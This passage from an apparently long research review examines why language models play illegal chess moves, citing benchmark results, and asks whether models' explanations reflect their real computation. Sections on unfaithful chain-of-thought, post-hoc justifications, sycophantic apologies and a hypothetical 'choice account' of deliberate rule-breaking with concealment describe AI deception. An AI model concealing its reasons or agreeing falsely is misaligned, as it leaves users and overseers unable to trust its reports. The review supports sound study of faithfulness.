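| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 77.3 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2 | 75.3 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 93.4 | 96.5 |

The first four are reasoning models, and all of them did much worse with only a transcript. In responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao, the researchers found the models trying to rebuild the board in writing, which was especially difficult in conversations of more than 90 turns. The reasoning models' illegal moves also tended to come in longer conversations than their legal ones. The representation account predicts this, although here the board is in the model's written reasoning as well as its activations. Some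 of these failures may have been unfinished answers, because the experiment limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens.

The other four models made legal moves slightly more often when given a transcript than when given a position. The researchers describe GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B as "lazy" because they mostly continued from the last move in the conversation without rebuilding the board. That fits the completion account, since a transcript looks like the game records in a model's training data. But a network can track a board without writing anything down, as Karvonen's chess models do, and these models may be better at tracking a board this way than at decoding FEN. In either case, losing track of the game can't explain why they chose an illegal move about 30 per cent of the time when the prompt gave the position.

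### Positions unlike those in real games

Pleiss and colleagues studied this kind of failure in the most detail. They used three sets of 500 positions: familiar, intermediate and random. They gave each position in FEN and asked for the best move. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To make the intermediate positions, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. To make the random positions, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Few of those positions could arise in a real game.

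| Model | Move notation | Familiar: illegal (%) | Intermediate: illegal (%) | Random: illegal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | UCI | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | UCI | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | UCI | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | UCI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SAN | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SAN | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

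These figures count unreadable answers as illegal moves. The GPT answers date from September and October 2025 and the others from March 2026, so the table doesn't cover any model released since. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the table doesn't show how they play at higher ones.

In one of the familiar positions, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, GPT-3.5 tried to play Qc8 as Black, although Black's own bishop is on c8. The newer models made legal moves, and two of the three answers were a6, the most familiar reply.

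Pleiss and colleagues argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them may slow down on a strange board but shouldn't break the rules more often. They cite an experiment in which human experts and novices looked for checks on a simplified board. Both groups made errors less than 1 per cent of the time, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. The comparison is weak because finding a legal move on a crowded random board is harder, and nobody has tested people on these positions.

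### Checks, cut-off answers and notation

The three sets of positions differ in how often the player to move is in check, as well as in familiarity. The player was in check in 270 of the 500 random positions, compared with 17 of the intermediate ones and 2 of the familiar ones. A player in check can't make most ordinary moves, so a model that doesn't account for the check will probably choose an illegal move.

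This difference accounts for nearly all of the best performer's illegal moves. On random boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9 per cent of positions with a check but only about 0.9 per cent of the others. That is about 59 illegal moves in the 270 positions with a check and 2 in the remaining 230. The model therefore had hardly any trouble with the strangeness of the boards alone, but struggled specifically to notice a check or find a legal answer to it.

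The other models had trouble even when the player to move was not in check. Without checks, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 per cent in intermediate positions to 51.7 per cent in random ones. Checks made this worse. In one random position where White was in check, GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn on b7 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight, but neither move got White out of check. Toshniwal and colleagues' small chess model also had trouble when its king was in check, so this weakness isn't limited to general-purpose models.

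The figure of 72.0 per cent is too high an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.6 makes illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers to random positions hit that limit. All 200 began with free-form reasoning, although the prompt asked for only a short structured answer. Excluding them lowers the rate to 54.3 per cent, but that isn't a fair estimate either, because Claude may have reasoned at length mainly about the hardest positions.

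Some of the other errors involve notation. Each answer gave the move in both SAN and UCI. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave an illegal move 33.8 per cent of the time in SAN and 29.7 per cent in UCI. For GPT-4o, the rates were 41.5 and 36.7 per cent. Some of these models' illegal SAN moves must therefore have been legal moves written incorrectly, for instance without the extra letter that shows which of two knights is moving. GPT-3.5, however, did worse in UCI. In both notations, the illegal-move rate rises from familiar to random positions.

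This evidence doesn't settle whether the models were completing familiar text. In the position with the pawn on b7, GPT-4o answered "b7g7+", which would move a pawn five squares sideways. Such a string hardly ever appears in chess records, so completing familiar text doesn't explain this example well. Pleiss and colleagues don't report how often the models' illegal moves appear in real games, which would be a better test than a single example.

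### Misreading the position

A model that receives a position in FEN has to decode it, which involves counting empty squares. Even a model that knows the rules perfectly could miscount, misplace a piece and make an illegal move.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found many errors of this kind when they asked six models to evaluate positions. They removed all the pawns from 500 positions and rotated each board by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moved to h8. Both versions were legal. They instructed the models to withhold an evaluation if a position was illegal. Of the models' 3,000 responses to rotated boards, 1,324 wrongly called the position illegal or impossible, and 818 of those included the claim that one side had more than one king. One response from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, listed White kings on d1 and e1 when the board had only one White king.

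The rotation put White's king on one of the two rows nearest Black's side in 444 of the 500 positions. White's king starts the game on e1, so Claude may have partly processed the board as if it were in its usual orientation. This would be a version of the completion account in which familiarity distorts how the model reads the position as well as which move it writes. However, the models also gave no evaluation for 355 boards before the rotation, when removing the pawns had already made those boards unusual.

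Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two White kings, no Black king or a White pawn on the first row. The six models rejected between 44.2 per cent (DeepSeek Chat) and 96.0 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of them. Gemini was the only one that reasoned before answering, which may have helped.

A model with a high rejection rate could know the rules or could be too ready to call positions illegal. Grok 4.1 Fast erred in both directions, giving a numerical evaluation to 222 of the 500 illegal positions and withholding at least one evaluation in 387 of the 500 pairs of legal boards in the rotation test. Because the models did not have to choose moves, the experiment shows that they misread unusual boards but not how many illegal moves this causes.

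*ChessArena* tested reading and rule-following together by giving models a position and asking which piece was on a given square and where it could legally move. GPT-4.1 named the piece correctly 98.0 per cent of the time, but only 89.3 per cent of the moves it listed were legal, and it found 92.1 per cent of the legal moves. Most of its errors therefore did not come from misidentifying the piece, though they could have come from misreading the squares around it.

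Doubao scored 99.9 per cent on both measures of its move lists in this test, but when it had to find a good move, it chose a legal one only 90.7 per cent of the time. It evidently could identify legal moves but didn't always use that ability. A possible reason is that a model searching for a strong move tends to favour captures and checks that would be excellent if they were legal.

### Updating a position that the prompt supplies

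A model that plans ahead or follows a transcript also has to work out how each move changes the board. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a position in FEN and one to five legal moves, then asked for the resulting position. All six models scored 0.0 per cent. They were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small by current standards.

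Hwang and colleagues conclude that these models lack an adequate internal model of chess. They may be right, but the test didn't separate mistakes about chess from mistakes in writing FEN, so a score of zero gives little detail about what went wrong. The answer had to be a complete position, and a model that moved the right piece but miscounted the empty squares in one row would fail.

Larger models can update a chess position much more reliably. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested four models on 35 games, including chess. They supplied each game's rules in a formal language where every state is a list of facts and every rule derives new facts from old ones. One task was to write the next state, given a state and a move. Another was to list every legal move. The table shows how often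 an answer was completely correct.

| Model | Next state, chess (%) | All legal moves, chess (%) | Next state, 35 games (%) | All legal moves, 35 games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 15 | 95.6 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 0 | 83.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 0 | 80.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 0 | 31.3 | 14.1 |

The models applied the update rule better than the validity rule, especially in chess. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves and omitting even one makes the list wrong. A model that judged each of 30 moves correctly 94 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 16 per cent of the time. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 15 per cent doesn't mean it would usually play an illegal move, since in a game it needs to find only one legal move at a time.

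Errors accumulated when the models had to follow several moves. Five moves into a chess game, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state 65 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 per cent and GPT-OSS 5 per cent. If GPT-OSS had stayed 80 per cent accurate on each move, about a third of its answers would have been right, so it seems to have had extra trouble working from states it had to derive itself. The chess scores are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests only about 20 trials each, so small differences between them are unreliable.

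### Unfamiliar rules and unfamiliar names

A model given a game's rules won't necessarily use only those rules. Świechowski and colleagues noticed that the description of a game called *farmers* lacked two rules one would expect. It didn't make players lose goods of a different type when they bought or grew a new item. The game was still playable, and the correct answer was to keep the goods, but the models removed them as though the missing rules were there.

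When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained any mistakes, it pointed out that the rules were missing, but it still followed the more natural version of the game when simulating it. This looks like the gap between reciting a rule and following it, except that the model added a restriction instead of ignoring one. In another game, *battlebrushes*, players could move only up, down, left or right, but the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble combining the movement rule with a separate definition of adjacent squares. The models may instead have borrowed diagonal movement from more familiar games.

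In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked models whether short openings were legal. GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal setup. The rules for which moves are legal and how they change the board stayed the same, so the result shows reliance on the usual setup more than ignorance of how pieces move. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is not a guide to current performance.

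Świechowski and colleagues tested models by changing the names in the rules but keeping the rules themselves the same. A model that moves a "rook" correctly only because it has read about rooks should fail when the rules call the piece something else. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right state after five moves, averaged over the 35 games.

| Model | Original names (%) | Random strings (%) | "term1", "term2" and so on (%) | Unrelated dictionary words (%) |
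|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS. Gemini was still right more than half the time even when the names were misleading words such as "chair", while GPT-OSS lost most of its accuracy. The effect on Gemini also grew with the length of the game, with the "term1" version lowering its accuracy by about 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

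These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the completion account, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could hardly have memorised continuations for games described in random strings, so it must have applied the rules it was given. But familiar names clearly helped, and ordinary words with the wrong meanings hurt exact answers the most. So a model can follow a formal rule and still be misled by associations from its training data.

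### Invalid moves when the legal ones are available

When a prompt lists the legal moves, an invalid answer can't come from failing to work out which moves are legal. *LLM CHESS* tested this in complete games against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could request the board, request the legal moves, or make a move. A model lost if it gave three invalid responses in a row or went ten conversation turns without moving.

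Invalid responses of this kind ended an average of 71.9 per cent of games for the 29 non-reasoning models in the main comparison and 24.4 per cent for the 15 reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60 per cent of its games this way, while o3 with medium reasoning won every game.

Illegal moves were a minority of the errors. In a larger set of 76 models, there were about 123 unreadable responses and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some models wrote long comments instead of naming one of the three actions. Others repeatedly requested the board and the legal moves without playing. A benchmark that combines all these failures measures how well models follow the format as much as how well they know chess.

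A follow-up experiment supports this interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller GPT model proposed answers, and a third model, which was better at following instructions, wrote the final response. No game then ended because of an invalid response, and the score against the random opponent rose from 32.3 to 62.9 per cent, where 50 means equal wins and losses. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9 to 78.9 per cent. Much of these models' trouble was therefore in giving their move as a valid response, although the extra GPT proposals may also have raised the scores.

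The 75 illegal moves per 1,000 are harder to explain. Models could avoid them by asking for the list of legal moves, but in some cases a model had the list in its conversation and still named a move that wasn't on it. The model could have miscopied a move or defaulted to a familiar one. It could also have made the illegal move deliberately, but the experiment didn't vary the models' incentives to test that.

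In *ChessArena*, a list of legal moves helped the weakest players most. Qwen3-8B chose a legal move 9.8 per cent of the time from the position alone and 96.2 per cent of the time with the list. Its main problem must have been working out which moves were legal, since it could usually write one in the required format. Seed-Coder-8B chose a legal move only 59.3 per cent of the time even with the list, so it had serious trouble following the instructions.

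Training can correct much of this. *ChessArena* trained Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and on reasoning from games between models, then by reinforcement learning. The trained model chose a legal move 87.6 per cent of the time without being given a list of legal moves. Hwang and colleagues trained similar-sized models by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that explained how each piece moves, but the models learned nothing useful unless the prompt also listed the legal moves. The researchers take this as evidence that the models knew too little about chess. Another reason may be that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does occasionally, so a model that almost never finds a legal move gets little feedback. The earlier training in *ChessArena* raised Qwen3-8B's rate of legal moves to 66.3 per cent before reinforcement learning began, which would have avoided that problem.

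### The format of the prompt

If a model could read positions and apply the rules robustly, the format of the board in the prompt shouldn't matter much. *LLM CHESS* compared three formats in 30 games each. With low reasoning effort, o4-mini scored 73.3 per cent against the random opponent when the board was shown as chess symbols, 88.3 per cent with a diagram made of letters and 95.0 per cent with FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored between 61.7 and 63.3 per cent in all three. A format that hinders one model may therefore make little difference to another, although these scores reflect the quality of play as well as legality.

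When the models were given the board in FEN but could no longer ask for legal moves, o4-mini's score fell from 95.0 to 86.7 per cent and Grok's from 63.3 to 36.7 per cent. When the prompt supplied both the board and the legal moves, so the models only had to choose a move, both scored higher than they had originally, o4-mini at 96.7 per cent and Grok at 71.7 per cent. Some of the models' apparent weakness at chess therefore came from having to manage the conversation.

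Hu and colleagues had models evaluate positions from the first 20 half-moves of real games, given once in FEN and once as a plain list of each piece's square. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in 97.4 per cent of positions, but Grok 4.1 Fast's were that close in only 54.2 per cent. GPT-5.1 seems to read FEN well when the position is ordinary. But it usually gave very different evaluations of equivalent positions when the board was rotated, so it probably had trouble with unusual boards rather than with FEN in general.

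The notation for moves also matters. Hwang and colleagues' models learned much better when they answered in SAN than in UCI, perhaps because SAN is more common in training data. It made little difference whether the prompt gave the board in FEN or as a transcript, but the models had a list of legal moves in both cases.

Models can also play better when they treat the game transcript as a document to continue. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model designed to complete text, played far better than newer chat models. In a follow-up, chat models improved when they had to repeat the whole game before choosing a move. These tests measured playing strength, so they bear on legality only indirectly. They suggest that the chat format can hide a model's ability, so failure in one format is weak evidence that a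 model doesn't represent the board. It is also unclear why repeating the game helped, since it could help a model track the position or just make the prompt look more like its training data.

### Written reasoning

Longer reasoning reduces illegal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate, its rate of illegal moves in UCI fell from 3.0 per cent to zero in familiar positions, from 21.0 per cent to zero in intermediate ones, and from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent in random ones. It used about 3,400 tokens on average per familiar position, 11,800 per intermediate position and 17,000 per random position. Writing out its reasoning lets a model work in more steps than its layers alone allow, so it can check one line of squares after another.

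Reasoning removed about four-fifths of GPT-5's illegal moves on boards it had almost certainly never seen, and nearly all the remaining illegal moves occurred when the player to move was in check. These results don't fit very well with the suggestion by Pleiss and colleagues that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, because a model that could only retrieve familiar positions shouldn't have improved so much. They point out that each extra token improved the quality of play less on random boards than on familiar ones, but this may simply mean that random boards take longer to work through.

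A few sentences of reasoning don't have the same effect. *ChessArena* tested four non-reasoning models both when they could explain their thinking before moving and when they had to answer immediately.

| Model | Legal moves when reasoning was allowed (%) | Legal moves when the model had to answer at once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2 | 69.1 |
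| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7 | 56.3 |

These figures are for positions given without a list of legal moves. Three of the four models made more legal moves when they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Written reasoning evidently helps only if the model uses it to check the position. A model that writes about plans and attacks may choose a move that fits them but breaks the rules. The reasoning must also come before the move. Pleiss and colleagues asked each model for a short rationale, but the required format put it after the move, so it couldn't have helped the model find a legal one.

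## Do models' explanations report why a move was made?

A model that has played an illegal move can usually give a reason for it. But that reason is a separate output, and whatever produced the move may not have influenced it. Whether an explanation describes the board accurately therefore doesn't show whether it gives the real cause of the move. Suppose a model plays Bxf7+ with its bishop on b5 because it encodes the bishop on c4. The explanation "my bishop on c4 attacks f7" is then false about the board but correctly identifies the cause of the error.

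The timing of an explanation also matters. Reasoning written before a move is part of the input for that move and can help cause it. A justification written afterwards can't have caused the move, though it may still describe the cause correctly. If a model admits a mistake only after the user objects, the objection may have caused the admission.

### What each account predicts

If the completion account is right, the model should explain Bxf7+ with the usual commentary on that sacrifice, such as that it draws out the king, whatever led to the move. If the representation account is right, the explanation should match the board the model encodes, including any errors. A model that encodes the bishop on c4 should mention c4 even though the transcript puts it on b5. If the choice account is right, the model should either admit that it broke the rule on purpose or conceal this, and it should conceal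 this more often when admitting it is penalized.

The wording of an explanation can't show whether it reports why the move was made, because each of these answers could have another cause. Commentary on Bxf7+ often mentions a bishop on c4, so a model could mention one because the phrase is familiar, or because it inferred the square from the move it just played. A model that confesses to cheating could be imitating stories about cheats. Experimenters therefore have to change a possible cause and see whether the explanation changes with it.

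### Reasons written before the move

Written reasoning can help a model get the right answer. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a chess position in FEN and write the position that follows a given move. The model got at most 61.3 per cent of positions exactly right when its reasoning stayed in FEN, and up to 91.2 per cent when it first redrew the board as a diagram. The inputs and required answers were the same, so the model was probably using the diagram it had written.

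Even useful reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. A similar test in chess would tell the model that a grandmaster had played Bxf7+ in the same position.

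*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct method, which researchers applied to Claude models. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. In the chess example, an experimenter could change "bishop on c4" to "bishop on b5" in the reasoning just before the model names its move. If the model still played Bxf7+, that phrase probably didn't lead to the move.

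Such failures also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two opposite questions and change their argument to justify it. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely. If a model answered "yes" when asked whether Bxf7+ was legal and "yes" again when asked whether it was illegal, at least one of its arguments would support a false conclusion about the position.

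Training can also produce a model whose written reasoning doesn't match its moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess. One learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to write out the best sequence of four to six moves, counting both players' moves. After reinforcement learning, the two performed about equally well, but the first version's reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose, while the second's stayed consistent. Reasoning that is inconsistent with a move almost certainly didn't cause it, but even consistent reasoning may not be the cause.

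Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a chess player called Queen by connecting a small language model to a neural chess network. Queen's estimated rating on Lichess's scale is 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers use playing strength to measure the "accuracy" of Queen's explanations, so the rating shows that Queen recommends good moves, not that it gives the true reasons for them. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5 for sound use of chess ideas and freedom from false statements. Queen, the strongest player of the three models graded, scored lowest at 2.76. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.30, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was grading itself, scored 3.61.

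Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether Queen merely copies the chess network's move and adds a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen's choice differed from the network's in 538. This is good evidence against copying, but a model that picked its own move and then made up a reason would differ just as often. In the paper's printed example, Queen's move appears before its analysis of the opponent's reply, so that analysis came too late to affect the choice.

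### Justifications written afterwards

The clearest example of a model's explanation not matching its computation comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so researchers could detect the mismatch only by examining the network's internals. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training shaped its actual method only by whether it gave the right answers.

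The same could easily happen in chess. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models differ from people in using many mechanisms in parallel. Othello-GPT finds legal moves with hundreds of local checks. If a chess model works similarly, a full report of its computation would be a long list of partial rules, and a short explanation such as "bishops move diagonally" would leave out most of what happened, even without any incentive to conceal it.

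Researchers can at least check whether an explanation describes the board correctly. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), people who rated computer-written commentary complained that it mentioned pieces that weren't there. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) made such checks systematic in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They gave six models 325 pairs of a position and a move and asked them to explain the move to a club player. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into small claims and checked them with chess software. According to one explanation, a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked b4 and prepared to invade along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

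| Model | False claims, no chess tools (%) | False claims, with tools (%) | Spotting bad moves, no tools (F1 × 100) | Spotting bad moves, with tools (F1 × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | not tested | 40.9 | not tested |
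| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | not tested | 27.6 | not tested |

The smaller Qwen models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal continuations. Without tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided those errors but lost track of the position in sequences of several moves. The true error rates may be higher than those in the table. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the claims GPT-5.4 had judged, and they agreed with 83 to 94 per cent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 per cent of its acceptances.

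The experimenters supplied every move, so the models had no reasons of their own to report. But the study shows that a model can readily justify a move it didn't choose. The last two columns measure whether the commentary criticised mistakes and blunders, which made up 41 of the 265 moves in this part of the test. A model that never criticised a move would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100. GPT-5.4's score of 12.5 without tools means it missed more than half of the bad moves. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to act as instructors explaining a move. But if a model can explain a blunder as though it were sound, its confident explanation of its own illegal move is weak evidence that it had a good reason for it.

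The accuracy of a model's commentary depends partly on what the model has learned about the board. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to comment on positions in FEN, its error rate was 39.0 per cent, but this fell to 23.2 per cent when they first trained it to find best moves, legal moves and next positions. The representation account predicts this kind of improvement. However, when the commentary task showed the board as a diagram, the same preliminary training in FEN slightly raised the error rate, from 32.2 to 35.7 per cent. Much of what the model had learned therefore seems to have depended on how the board was written.

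### Recovering a move from its explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it explains. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move and had a second model guess it from the position and the remaining text. When the second model was also GPT-4.1-mini, its guess matched the original move 38 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the puzzle's correct solution only 6 to 9 per cent of the time.

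The explanation may not have caused those matches, because a model that sees the same position twice may choose the same move twice. Parfenova ran controls for this with two other decoders on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each decoder's first guess was GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
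| Position and explanation with the move removed | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Position and complete explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |

Explanations with the move removed helped the decoders by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The decoders did well only when they could read the move in the text. So apart from the move itself, the explanations seem to have contained little information that pointed to one move over another. The decoders' weakness may partly explain the small gain, since they returned no readable move in more than half of the cases with the move removed.

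Explanations that used standard chess vocabulary were easier to match with a move, but the moves were not reliably better. In rook endings, the decoder recovered the move in 52.0 per cent of cases where GPT-4.1-mini's explanation used an idea typical of such endings, and in 40.0 per cent of the others. The move was correct in 9.2 per cent of the cases with such an idea and 14.3 per cent of those without. The completion account explains this well, because a model could write phrases that suit a type of ending without having worked out the position.

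An explanation can also influence a model's move even when it is about a different position. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank all the legal moves in the same 50 puzzles. In the test of brief explanations, the model put the correct move in its top three 42 per cent of the time when it was given only the position, and 26 per cent of the time when it first read an explanation from another puzzle. In the test of explanations that worked through calculations, the share fell from 40 to 22 per cent.

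Judging by the rates for each type of ending, only about half of the moves that GPT-4.1-mini explained in these puzzles were legal, but the main results don't separate legal moves from illegal ones. If they did, researchers could check whether the explanations of illegal moves describe boards on which those moves would be legal.

### Reports that depend on earlier activations

The experiments on commentary leave open whether a model can report anything about its own earlier processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some Claude models sometimes can. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked it to name the word that came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

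Next, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The edit used a vector

v(w) = h(w) − average of h(w′)

Here h(w) is the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word w, and the average is over the same prompt with other words. The model accepted "bread" as its intended answer more often with the planted concept than without it. Lindsey tried this with 50 random sentence-word pairs. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

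Two controls support the conclusion that the model was using its earlier activations. Planting a random concept instead of the one that matched the filled-in word didn't have a similar effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the word had appeared. If the model had been judging only from the visible text, changing its earlier activations would have made no difference.

But the model's new answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Its report depended on an earlier internal state but didn't give the real cause of the output. Lindsey suggests the network may have a fairly simple mechanism for checking whether an output was likely given its earlier activations.

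A mechanism like that could help a model recognise that it had been about to play Bxf7+. It wouldn't show why the model was going to play the move, because the model could truthfully report that intention under any of the three accounts.

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the best settings. In 100 trials without an edit, it never claimed to detect a planted concept. The experiments used few prompts and an artificial kind of edit, and don't cover models released since Claude Opus 4.1.

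Earlier studies that Lindsey reviews give mixed evidence. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no further advantage for self-prediction. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. So models can sometimes report what influences their decisions, though a stable preference may be easier to report than a momentary mistake about one bishop.

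### Apologies and false accusations

When a user objects that Bxf7+ is illegal, a model may check the board again and find the mistake, or it may apologise only because the user objected. An experiment that challenges only illegal moves can't distinguish between the two, because the model correctly admits a mistake in both cases. The experimenter also needs to tell the model that some of its legal moves were illegal.

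Suppose a model, when challenged, apologises for 95 per cent of its illegal moves and 60 per cent of its legal ones. If half of the challenged moves are illegal, an apology raises the probability that a move is illegal from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)).

No published study appears to have run this control on chess moves. The closest evidence comes from *MT-PingEval* (2026), in which two models with different information about a chess problem had to agree on one of two answers. When one model proposed a wrong answer before the final turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it about as often as chance would predict, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more often than chance. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a user's wrong suggestion reduced the accuracy of every model tested. Some of the best performers became especially vulnerable when the suggestion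 came with an argument written by another model. These results make it likely that some apologies for chess moves are mere agreement, but they don't show how many.

If a model apologises for illegal moves and defends legal ones, that is good evidence that it can tell the two apart when challenged. This doesn't show that it could do so when it played the move, because the objection may have led it to check more carefully. The reason it gives may not come from the original computation either. A model that writes "I forgot that my bishop was on b5" could have worked this out by rereading the transcript, as an outside observer could. Researchers could test this by having a different model explain the same errors. If its explanations predicted the first model's encoded board just as well, there would be little reason to think that the first model had special access to the cause.

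### Testing an explanation of Bxf7+

No published study appears to have traced an illegal chess move to its cause and then checked the model's explanation against it. An experimenter with access to a model's activations could collect games in which the model plays Bxf7+ with its bishop on b5, and use a probe to read the bishop's encoded square just before the move. The experimenter would then ask the model why it played the move and where the bishop had been, without suggesting that anything was wrong. If the model named c4 when the probe read c4, and b5 when the probe read b5, its explanations would at least match the encoded board.

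The experimenter could check whether the model was inferring the square from the move by taking games in which it was about to play Ba4 and replacing that move with Bxf7+. A model with access to its earlier processing should often report that it did not choose Bxf7+. If it gave the same explanation as it did for moves it chose, it probably inferred the explanation from the move.

The experimenter could then adapt Lindsey's method by changing the bishop's encoded square from b5 to c4, before filling in Bxf7+ in some trials and after it in others. If only the earlier edit made the model accept the move as its own and place the bishop on c4, the explanation would depend on the board the model had encoded before the move. To test whether the wrong square leads to the move, the experimenter would also need to make the earlier edit and let the model choose freely. If Bxf7+ didn't become more likely,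 the wrong square wouldn't explain the move, even if the model gave it as the reason.

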